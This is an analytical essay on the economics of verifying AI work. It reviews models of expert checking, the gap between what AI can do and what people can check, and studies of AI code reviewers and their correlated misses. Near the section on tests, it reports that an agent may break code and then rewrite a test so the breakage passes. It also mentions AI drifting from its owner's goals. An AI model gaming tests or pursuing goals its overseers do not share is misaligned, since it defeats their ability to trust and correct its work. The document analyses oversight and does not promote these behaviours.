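A firm can also let AI answer the questions novices used to take to experts. The AI can answer questions up to difficulty r. Experts handle anything harder, and they also check all the work novices do on the AI's advice and correct the errors.

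In this case, the firm's preferred level of novice knowledge is W(c + eh)/k, or 0.31 in the example. This level doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because lowering novices' knowledge by one step always turns one step of their own work into AI-guided work that takes the same time to check.

Adopting the AI becomes profitable once its capability passes 0.48, halfway between the old and new levels of novice knowledge. At that point, expert time jumps from 0.28 to 0.48 per problem, and the span of control falls from 3.6 to 2.1. The firm has replaced novices who could solve problems up to 0.65 with novices who can solve them up to 0.31, and the AI can solve them only up to 0.48. Problems between 0.48 and 0.65, which novices used to solve alone, now go to experts. The firm accepts this because lower novice pay offsets the cost of the extra expert time. Expert time then falls as the AI improves,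 but it stays above its old level until capability reaches about 0.96.

The jump partly reflects the assumption that capability is free and arrives on its own. In an appendix, the firm instead chooses how much capability to buy. A firm that adopts then goes straight to a capability of at least 0.96 in this example, and the span doesn't drop.

AI can also help the experts, by finding information or drafting a reply to a novice's question. In the model, this changes consultation time from h to (1 − r + e)h, where r is the share of time saved and e is the error rate. Errors add time because an expert who gets a wrong draft still has to go through the whole consultation. The firm adopts the AI if e is less than r. At capability 0.3, expert time rises slightly, to 0.31, because the firm again hires less knowledgeable novices. At 0.9, it falls to 0.14, so one expert can support about seven novices.

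This last result looks better for experts than any other with human checkers, but the model assumes that experts recognize a bad draft without spending any time checking it. If they needed the same 0.3 of a period to check each draft, AI would have to shorten consultations by more than 47.5 percent before the firm gained anything.

### When the span narrows before it widens

The revised paper's main finding about hierarchies is that the span of control narrows before it widens in all four deployments, but its formulas put conditions on this. With augmentation in either layer, the span narrows at first only if novices solved more than half of all problems alone before AI. With automation in the novice layer, it narrows only if they solved fewer than half, so the same firm could never see this pattern in both novice-layer deployments.

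In the running example, novices solve 65 percent of problems before AI, so automation widens the span from the start. If the helping cost is 0.5 instead of 0.8, they solve only 41 percent. Automation then narrows the span slightly at first, from 3.4 without AI to about 3.2 when the AI does 30 percent of the problems, but widens it to about 11 when the AI does 90 percent. An assistant for novices would widen the span in this firm at every level of AI capability.

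An assistant narrows the span because the firm needs more expert time for the same amount of work, whereas automation narrows it because the number of novices falls faster than their requests for help. With automation, expert time still falls, in this case from 0.30 to 0.25 per problem. A fall in the number of juniors per senior therefore doesn't show whether a company's seniors have become busier.

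All these figures are per problem, and the model holds the number of problems fixed, so the experts' total load still grows with the firm's output.

### If firms could skip the checks

The June 2025 version shows how much depends on making every firm check. It covers AI assistants for novices, and lets the firm use their answers unchecked and lose the value of the wrong ones. Profit is then

1 − er(1 − z) − (w + ½kz²) − W(1 − r)(1 − z)h.

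The new term, er(1 − z), is the share of problems that the firm gets wrong. A check prevents this loss, but in the running example, checking one answer and correcting it if necessary takes 0.38 periods of expert time on average. That time is worth about 0.25, and the average loss prevented is only 0.1. The firm would gain from checking only if a check took less than about 0.07 of a period, and here it takes 0.3.

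If this firm could choose, it would not check the AI's work. At capability 0.9, working without checks would raise its profit from 0.52 to 0.62 per problem and reduce the expert time it needs from 0.28 to 0.07 periods. It would also get about 7 percent of its problems wrong.

The revised version justifies compulsory checks by the damage a wrong answer can do to the firm's reputation or its relationship with a client. In this example, an error has to cost about 2.5 times the value of a solved problem before checking is worthwhile. A wrong clause in a merger agreement could easily cost that much, but a mistake in an internal summary probably wouldn't. According to the paper, its predictions should hold best in software, law and financial analysis, where errors are costly and an answer is usually right or wrong. They should be weaker in design or advertising, where people may disagree about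 what counts as an error.

Xu and colleagues also find that checking can make unreliable AI worth using. In the example, a firm that didn't check would reject an assistant that was wrong 55 percent of the time, while a firm that checked would adopt it. When errors are rare and checks are slow, having to check can instead make AI not worth using. With a 10 percent error rate, a firm that had to check would reject the assistant if each check took more than 0.72 of a period, even though it would use the assistant unchecked.

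Compulsory checks can even widen the span of control, because a firm facing slow checks may hire novices who know more, use the assistant less and ask for less help. The June 2025 paper highlights this result, but it requires rather special conditions. At capability 0.3 in the example, it happens only if a check takes between about 0.67 and 0.72 of a period.

An appendix to the same version considers AI agents that can attempt any problem alone. If their error rate is low enough, the firm employs nobody and accepts the errors. With a 10 percent error rate and the other values used here, its profit would be 0.90 per problem, compared with 0.40 before AI. This assumes that the agents cost nothing to run. The firm would then employ people only if a rule required them to check the agents' work.

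Firms can also check some AI work without checking all of it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), which is about AI in research, proposes automatic checks for routine matters, human inspection of flagged results and random samples, and full review for high-stakes claims. Xu and colleagues' model cannot represent selective checking of this kind. In their model, every AI answer is equally likely to be wrong and does the same damage if it is, so if one check is worthwhile, all are. Where answers differ in risk, the model probably overstates how much checking a sensible firm would do.

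### How much depends on the other assumptions

The prediction that assistants lead firms to hire less knowledgeable novices is sensitive to how assistants help. In the main model, an assistant helps novices only with problems they couldn't otherwise solve. Real assistants also speed up work people already know how to do. When an appendix to the revised version adds this effect, knowledgeable novices become more valuable, because the assistant speeds up more of their work.

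A modest speed-up on familiar work can reverse the result. In the running example at capability 0.3, a speed-up of about 12 percent cancels the fall in novice knowledge. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Cui and colleagues that a coding assistant raised software developers' productivity by 26 percent. If familiar work went that much faster, the firm would want novices with knowledge 0.82, up from 0.65 before AI. At capability 0.9, cancelling the fall would take a speed-up of nearly 50 percent. Whether an assistant lowers entry requirements therefore depends on how much of its benefit comes from new abilities and how much from speed, which firms could measure.

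The model also lets the firm hire any level of knowledge it wants at a fixed price, and none of the appendices relaxes this assumption. If many firms automated routine work at once, they would all look for novices who already knew 80 percent of the job, and their pay would presumably rise. These novices would also need somewhere to learn the job, but AI would be handling the routine problems they might once have learned on. Ide and Talamàs let pay adjust across the whole economy, but their model doesn't require anyone to check the AI's work.

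In the main model, the AI's error rate does not change with its capability. In an appendix, the error rate falls as capability rises, and the effects on novice knowledge keep the same direction. If the error rate falls from 10 percent at capability 0.3 to about 1.4 percent at capability 0.9, expert time at 0.9 is 0.25 instead of 0.28, and checking takes up three-quarters of that 0.25.

In the June 2025 version, Xu and colleagues also test an error rate that rises with the difficulty of the problem. The main patterns hold, but the test covers only firms that don't check. Xu and colleagues defend a constant rate by citing a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools made errors about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. That study covers only one profession and one generation of tools.

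Experts in the main model know everything. In an appendix to the revised version, the firm chooses how much its experts should know, and full knowledge remains the best choice unless knowledge is very expensive. But experts must still know at least as much as the AI whose work they check, so the appendix doesn't cover AI that solves problems no expert at the firm could solve.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for running teams of people and AI, assumes this will happen and recommends that firms not hand a task to AI if nobody can verify the result. But it points out that checking is generally easier than doing. For example, a developer who couldn't write an optimal sorting algorithm can verify that one works. If so, the model overstates how much work should go to experts. If novices could check half of the assistant's answers to problems beyond them, expert time at capability 0.9 would fall from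 0.28 to about 0.22, ignoring the extra time novices spend. Novice checking, too, is more likely to work in software than in law or medicine, where recognizing a wrong answer may take most of the knowledge needed to find the right one.

No appendix relaxes the assumption that checks catch every error. If experts missed a quarter of the errors at capability 0.9, about 1.5 percent of the firm's finished work would be wrong. The experts would also have slightly less to do, because they would not correct the errors they missed. A firm with careless checkers would therefore look more efficient than one with careful checkers until its mistakes were found.

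The model can show who has to do the checking, but not whether they manage it, because it assumes that nobody hurries, loses concentration or forgets how to do the work. Other economists have begun to model vigilance and the loss of skill separately. Attention may be hardest to maintain in the job that experts have in the model at capability 0.9, where nine out of ten checks find nothing wrong.

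## The view that human checking will fall behind

Xu and colleagues treat the time a check takes as fixed, and their revised model makes firms check everything. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) drop the assumption that firms check everything and ask what happens as AI keeps getting cheaper. They argue that AI will produce a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check, and that firms will release much of it anyway. The economy's gains from AI would then depend mainly on how much of AI's work people can verify.

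### Two costs and four zones

The core of the paper is a small model that ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Automating task i costs

c_A(i) = i/K,

where K is computing power. A fuller version multiplies K by the stock of knowledge the AI can draw on, both public and private to the firm. Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i)/S,

where w is an expert's pay, t(i) is the time before anyone finds out whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. Some coding errors show up within milliseconds, when the program fails to compile, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it.

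AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than w. People can afford to check the task when checking costs less than a budget B, the most anyone would pay to have it checked. These two limits divide all work into four zones:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing a short function that a developer can test at once |
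| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a huge body of code that nobody can afford to read line by line |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-ups to fund before they have a product |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues also define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check.

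Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the time needed to check each one is proportional to its difficulty. AI can do the easiest 40 cheaply, and people have time to check the easiest 50.

| | AI can do cheaply | People can afford to check | AI does, people can check | AI does, too costly to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Computing power doubles | 80 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
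| It doubles, and experience falls by a fifth | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

More computing power makes AI useful for more tasks without making any of them easier to check. Of the 40 tasks that AI newly takes over, people can afford to check only ten. If experts also lose experience, some work that used to be safe becomes too expensive to check.

The model fits the early adoption of AI, which spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge a result in seconds. But those were also among the first things AI could do well, so this pattern is only weak evidence that checking matters.

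### Why a firm may release work it hasn't checked

Suppose checking an AI output costs $10 and catches every error. Two percent of outputs contain a serious error that does $1,000 of damage, so each unchecked output does $20 of damage on average. If the firm bears a fifth of that and its customers and the public bear the rest, skipping the check costs the firm $4 and saves it $10. The firm therefore skips it, although checking would leave the firm, its customers and the public $10 better off in total per output. The firm would start checking only if it bore more than half the damage.

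The firm in Xu and colleagues' first model also skipped checks that cost more than they saved, but it bore the whole loss itself. In Catalini and colleagues' model, most of the loss falls on other people, often much later. Their example is software that passes all its tests but contains a security flaw nobody notices until an unusual event triggers it. They call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. In the model, it equals the amount of AI work, times the share left unchecked, times the degree to which the AI has drifted from what people wanted. With 1,000 outputs, half of them unchecked, and a drift of a tenth, the harm is 50.

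Checking also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, which gives each firm another reason to do too little of it. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a firm that checks its work can't charge more for it.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that spending on checks falls to the minimum when firms face no liability. That conclusion depends on buyers being fooled. In the paper's full profit formula, a firm earns more when people can verify more of its AI's work, so it has a reason to check even without liability. The calculation behind the conclusion leaves this revenue out. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner whose AI diverts resources to goals the owner doesn't share. The owner always gains from some checking, because the first small amount costs almost nothing and recovers some of those resources. Owners may still check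 too little, but firms harmed by their own AI's mistakes are unlikely to stop checking altogether.

### A thin layer of people who sign off

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to become an "AI sandwich". At the top, a few directors set the firm's goals and turn vague aims into instructions and limits. AI agents do the work in the middle. At the bottom, experts look for hidden faults, approve the results and take responsibility for them. Managers who mainly coordinate other people's work would lose their jobs, and some firms may shrink to one director with many agents.

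Unlike novices, the agents in the sandwich don't flag the problems they couldn't solve, so someone has to decide which of their work to check closely. Since the experts can't read everything, they check samples and the riskiest cases. The paper predicts that checking will be most thorough where mistakes are expensive for the firm, as in health care, finance and defense. It also predicts that the best experts will gather in a few large firms that can afford to guarantee their results.

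Two forces are supposed to make this layer of experts thinner. Catalini and colleagues call one of them the "missing junior loop": people become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work removes their training. In the model, experience changes over time according to

change in S = routine work + simulated practice − d × S,

where d is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date. Experience therefore settles at the time spent on routine work and practice, divided by d. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10 percent of their experience a year. Experience settles at 5. If AI halves their routine work, it eventually falls to 2.5, and every check costs twice as much. Only half of that fall happens in the first seven years, so a firm can enjoy the savings long before it runs short of experts.

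They call the other force the "codifier's curse", in which experts help automate their own field by checking AI work. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the next version of the AI learns from the corrections. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge, but any expert who refuses to share it can expect a competitor to sell it instead.

### How much the model proves

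The paper has no original data and doesn't estimate any of the quantities in its model. Its central result, that AI's abilities outgrow people's capacity to check, follows directly from including computing power in the formula for automation but not in the one for checking. The model takes pay, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. Even under these assumptions, the gap stops growing once AI can do every task cheaply, unless people's experience declines, so the long-run warning depends on the missing junior loop.

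The formula for experience includes routine work and simulated practice but not time spent checking, so nobody in the model learns by reviewing AI's work. Yet the paper advises firms to train juniors by rotating them through supervised checking, which would be pointless if they learned nothing from it. If people learn even half as much from checking as from doing the work, the decline would be much smaller wherever checking replaces routine work.

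The argument about pay is more problematic. Catalini and colleagues warn that experts' pay may rise faster than their speed, making more experienced people more expensive checkers. For example, if pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience takes half as long but costs 2.8 times as much per hour, so each check costs 41 percent more. But then losing experience would make checks cheaper, while the missing junior loop argument requires it to make them more expensive. Both warnings can hold only if a shortage of experts raises pay at every level of experience, and the core model doesn't include a market for experts.

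The codifier's curse is also outside the core model, and it could widen or narrow the gap. The records experts leave behind, such as rejected drafts and reports of near misses, help AI do the work. They also make later checks cheaper, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend collecting them.

In this model, experts never run out of time to check AI's work. The share they can check depends on the kinds of tasks AI does, and stays the same even if AI does ten times as much of each. Human hours do matter for producing output and for keeping AI aligned with what people want. Xu and colleagues' model captures the limit on human time better, because each check uses part of the time an expert has in a period.

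The measurability gap is also an imperfect measure of the danger. Suppose AI can do 60 of 100 tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, although a third of the AI's tasks are too expensive to check. In the model, AI drifts from people's aims only when the gap is positive, so this AI would eventually become perfectly aligned and its unchecked work would do no harm. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked tasks are what matter, but they still use the gap to calculate drift.

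The paper doesn't derive the sandwich from its equations. The idea appears in a section on extensions, which gives the intuition and leaves the full mathematics for a later version.

Early readers disagreed about the paper. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, called it a "fun paper" and an example of taking very advanced AI seriously. *Theory Slop*, a critical post on Substack, reports that Clark also made a pointed remark about "theory slop", and calls the paper a "negative proof of concept for its own thesis." That charge is easy to make because the paper's acknowledgments thank four AI systems for "scalable execution" and credit the human authors with "intent and verification." Using AI to write a paper doesn't make its argument wrong. A better reason for doubt is the conflict between the two warnings about experts, which is the kind of problem a careful check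 should find.

### Is the cost of checking really fixed?

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology." In the paper's model, however, this time can change. In the example with 100 tasks, halving the time it takes to learn whether work is right doubles the number of tasks people can check, from 50 to 100. The 30 unchecked tasks can then be checked, even though computing power has doubled.

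Part of the apparent scarcity of human verification comes from how Catalini and colleagues define it. They count a check as human verification only while nobody has turned it into a measurable procedure. Once a team writes an automatic test, the test counts as execution, like the work it checks. The remaining checks take more work because the easier ones have been reclassified. A firm with good tests may have far less human checking to do than before, and in their model, this would count as progress in automation.

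The formula also combines two different costs. It includes the cost of the time until an error comes to light, on the grounds that the expert is responsible until then. But an expert can be responsible for many decisions at once, as a venture capitalist is for a whole portfolio, so a five-year wait doesn't cost five years of pay. The formula has no separate term for the time it takes to read and understand the work, which can be long even when a test would reveal errors at once.

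Among the practical ways to reduce the work of checking, better tests fit the formula well because they reveal errors sooner. Smaller changes help mainly because each one is easier to understand and any fault is easier to trace, but the total amount to read stays the same and somebody must still check that the parts work together. Tools that explain a change save reading time, but people may still miss the errors, as they did with the redesigned display in the user studies described earlier.

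A tool can sometimes remove a whole category of human checking. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a five-week project in which one researcher directed AI agents to build a chain of software and hardware, from an application to a processor design sent for manufacture. A small program checked every mathematical proof, and no person reviewed any. No incorrect proof entered the project's record. The researcher instead spent time on the designs and on the statements to be proved, because a correct proof of the wrong requirement would have been useless. This is one project in an unusually formal field, but it contradicts the idea that human checking must grow with AI's output.

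Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which models when firms will assemble AI services from outside suppliers, separates checks that are expensive because nobody has built the tools from those that require professional judgment. Better tools should solve the first problem, but where judgment is required, people may be unable to tell whether the work was good even after using it. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* similarly applies Catalini and colleagues' argument to argue that checking will hold back work where mistakes are costly and hard to see. This claim is narrower than Catalini and colleagues' and better supported.

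Tools that help people check AI work can also fail and need checking themselves. When Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* put this objection to Catalini, he agreed that new tools bring new risks, but compared good ones to a cockpit, which condenses a lot of information into a few signals a pilot can act on. He also argued that rules for reporting failures would let markets price the remaining risk. His answer implies that the cost of checking depends on investment, which is hard to reconcile with a limit set by biology.

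Farsight also asked whether the argument applies beyond software. Catalini replied that software is special because it has fast feedback and many automatic tests, but that AI can also learn from experts' corrections in law, finance and medicine. This supports the idea that the codifier's curse applies in those fields. The model implies that software should be among the easiest work to check, so if the argument is right, evidence from software will understate the checking problem in other fields.

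### Liability, insurance and practice

Catalini and colleagues' main remedy for unchecked work is to make firms pay for the damage it does. In the earlier example, a firm that bore all $20 of the expected damage would pay $10 for a check. They propose strict liability, compulsory insurance or capital reserves, along with standard incident reports so that insurers can estimate the risk. They expect firms to start selling guaranteed results, which they call "liability-as-a-service". Their example is an AI voice agent that ElevenLabs launched in February 2026, with insurance based on a certification that included simulated attacks.

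Guarantees have limits, however. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that AI's independent mistakes disappear faster than those shared by everyone using the same model. As AI improves, the remaining failures are therefore more likely to hit many clients at once, and the firm that promised to pay may not have the money. Courts may also refuse to enforce an agreed payment if they see it as a penalty. Some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their cover in January 2026. Bauer examines 24 combinations of service and jurisdiction. In eight of them, the law on penalties had been the tighter limit, but these exclusions make it the firm's ability to pay. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic risks of very advanced AI.

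Making a firm liable for the damage it causes also gives it no reason to pay for tools and knowledge that mostly help others. The paper therefore also recommends that governments fund shared records of failures, tools for seeing what AI agents do, and independent testers. Where checks remain too expensive, it recommends designing AI to fall back on cautious behavior when nobody can verify its work.

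Some people would rather restrict AI to assisting human workers. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this restriction lowers inequality but also lowers total output. Catalini told MIT Sloan that such limits are unlikely to last, because competition pushes firms to use AI fully.

Liability makes firms willing to pay more for checks, but it doesn't increase the number of people able to do them. If the number of experts is fixed, much of the extra money may just raise their pay. The paper proposes simulated practice, in which juniors work through realistic cases and rare failures, much as pilots train in flight simulators. In the example where routine work fell from half of people's time to a quarter, they would have to spend another quarter practicing to keep their experience at 5. Somebody has to pay for that time, which used to produce useful work. Catalini and colleagues also note that practice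 can bring people up to the limits of current knowledge but not past them, because AI can learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

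## The view that machines can do most of the checking

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to fall behind because people have to do it. Some software engineers reply that AI can do most of the checking. Software changes usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposed edits that need approval before they are merged into the main code. An AI reviewer can read and comment on a pull request, and automatic tests can run the new code. In a few fields, a proof checker can settle whether a result is correct. If these tools catch most errors, experts can go back to handling a few hard cases, as in the basic model.

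### The case against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human review of most code changes is no longer necessary. Firms use review to find defects, enforce style, pass on knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing, and Monperrus thinks agents can now do all of this more cheaply. A person usually reads only the lines that changed, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history. Monperrus also thinks human reviewers are easy to match, and cites a 2015 paper in which Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviews at Microsoft rarely caught deep errors of logic.

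Monperrus also argues that firms can't keep having people approve all the code that AI writes. AI-written code often looks right despite subtle errors, and reading it properly takes so long that reviewers approve it because the tests pass. The queue of code to review also grows as agents write more. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and call in a person only if the agent is unsure, the risk is high, the design is new or the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

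The paper has no new data, and much of its evidence concerns a skill other than reviewing. It reports that the best agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, rose from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in about two years. This shows that agents can fix problems somebody has described, but a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported.

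In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) takes a more moderate position. He maintains popular open-source projects and has AI agents sort incoming pull requests into those that look safe, those that need work and those that are risky. He spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones, reads the risky ones carefully and makes every merge decision himself. He also reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16 to 54 percent. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that many changes would otherwise get only a cursory review.

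### How many faults AI reviewers find

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, collected 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect into an open-source Python project, and had nine AI systems review them. The best systems found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8 percent of the defects, although AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful. A firm that judges its tool only by whether the comments are useful could therefore overrate it.

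Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, started instead from 234 problems that human reviewers had raised. They turned each problem into an automatic test, had a coding agent revise the code using the AI reviewer's comments, and ran the test on the result. Four AI tools each dealt with between 20 and 32 percent of the problems, and 41.5 percent were dealt with by at least one tool. The tools did worst on documentation and design, which depend heavily on a project's own conventions.

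Neither benchmark compares AI with people fairly. Every defect in Pereira and colleagues' set had already got past whatever review the project carried out, so human reviewers would score zero. Zhang and colleagues' set contains only problems that human reviewers found, so people score 100 percent. Together, the results show that AI reviewers find some faults people miss and miss many that people find, which supports using both more than replacing either. The strongest model Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, and newer models probably find more.

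False alarms seem to be less of a problem than missed faults. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments and considered 84 percent useful. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers mark under 1 percent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, though a correct finding isn't necessarily useful.

### How often developers act on the comments

Estimates of how often developers act on AI comments range from under 1 percent to over 70 percent, mainly because researchers count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI agents and classed about 71 percent as useful. It counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or said the problem was fixed, but people can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code.

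In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the change survived into the merged code. In 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI suggestions and 56.5 percent of human ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that developers acted on 60 percent of valid human comments and 0.9 to 19.2 percent of valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

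Low adoption doesn't mean most suggestions are wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. About 29 percent were incorrect and 16 percent were unnecessary. In another 24 percent, the AI had found a real problem, but the developer fixed it in a different way.

Even useful comments take time to deal with. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an early automated review tool at the appliance maker Beko. Developers marked 74 percent of its comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to more than eight. The trend varied between projects, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase.

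### Tests and proofs

An automatic test runs a program and compares the result with what somebody said it should be. Osmani recommends strict tests because, unlike an AI reviewer, they can't be swayed by a confident explanation. But he warns that an agent may break something and then rewrite the test so that the broken behavior passes. He therefore reads changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, and recommends mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests fail.

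Machine checking goes furthest in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it, and a small core program verifies every step of a proof. If the core program works correctly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

As in the hardware project described earlier, people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A correct formal version is that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the words "larger than n" are missing, the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement. Lean would rightly accept that proof, even though it shows only that one such pair exists.

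A program can meet its formal requirements and still be wrong. If a sorting program's output is only required to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The output must also be required to contain the same items as the input. Experts still have to check the requirements, which usually takes much less time than reading the program or its proof, so a proof checker can save them a lot of work. But nobody can write a complete formal definition of a good contract or a sound business plan.

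### When reviewers miss the same errors

Adding a second AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, 4 percent get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20 percent do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

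share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the two reviewers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When each reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.39 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |

The two middle values come from experiments. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 when pairs of models judged whether factual claims were true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At these levels, a second reviewer removes 50 to 60 percent of the errors the first one missed, compared with 80 percent if their misses were independent.

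Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more, so a firm should look first for an accurate second reviewer and then for one from a different company.

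Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli calculates that a panel of k models is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between the models. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more models would never raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. Many of these questions are ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so the figures don't carry over directly to code.

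Models also tend to make the same mistakes in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. In mathematics, a proof checker could pick out the one valid proof among 15 attempts.

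Better models may not stop AI reviewers from missing the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Two accurate reviewers may still let fewer errors through than two weak ones, but the second will catch fewer of the errors the first missed than its accuracy suggests.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that code review tools also tend to find the same problems. If their four tools had found problems independently, at least one of them would have dealt with about 69 percent of the problems, but the actual figure was 41.5 percent. Part of the overlap is probably because some problems are hard for any outsider to see.

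Osmani cites an experiment that seems to show the opposite. An engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places between them, and 93 percent of those were flagged by just one reviewer. Because the experiment covers only what the tools flagged, it can't show how many faults all four missed or how many flags were false alarms. Osmani recommends using different reviewers, but he also warns that models checking each other can be "both very sure and very wrong", a warning similar to Catalini and colleagues' about false confidence.

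An AI can also review its own work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 programming problems, then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewers could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Problems solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
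| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 left 12 of its own 33 failures unfixed when it reviewed them, and Claude left 7 of the same 33. Self-review therefore helped the weaker writer, but less than review by a stronger model did. Claude's own failures were harder to fix, and a weaker reviewer did more harm than good. Claude working alone solved 106 problems, slightly more than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, and cost about half as much. In this experiment, a firm would have done better to choose the better writer than to add a reviewer.

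*Broken by Default (2026)* tested whether AI models could recognize security flaws in their own code. It used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to prove that pieces of AI-written code were flawed. When the models reviewed the code they had written, they recognized 70 of 89 flawed pieces. Every piece was flawed, so the result doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms about safe code. CodeQL, a conventional security scanner, found none of the flaws.

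### What people do when AI checks first

Many firms already let AI agents check their own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review tools and benefits if firms worry about review. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, though most said people still review most or all AI-written code too. Only 14 percent said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Only 22 percent said their organizations track defects that reach users, so most would struggle to tell whether AI review was working.

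The effect on experts' time depends on how many errors the AI reviewer misses. In the earlier example, AI agents get 10 of every 100 problems wrong, an expert needs 0.02 of a period to check an output, and fixing an error takes another 0.1. Suppose an AI reviewer reads every output first, wrongly flags one in ten correct ones, and sends the expert only the outputs it flags.

| Errors the AI reviewer catches | Outputs the expert checks, per 100 | Agents per expert | Errors released, per 100 outputs |
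|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| All | 19 | 72 | 0 |
| 80% | 17 | 88 | 2 |
| One-third | 12 | 172 | 6.7 |

A worse AI reviewer makes the team look more efficient, as a careless human checker does, because the expert spends no time on errors the reviewer misses. Suppose the firm adds a second AI reviewer that also catches 80 percent of errors, and the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.39. The number of errors released falls from 2 to about 1 per 100 outputs. If the reviewers' false alarms are independent, the expert has to check 26 of every 100 outputs and can support about 70 agents.

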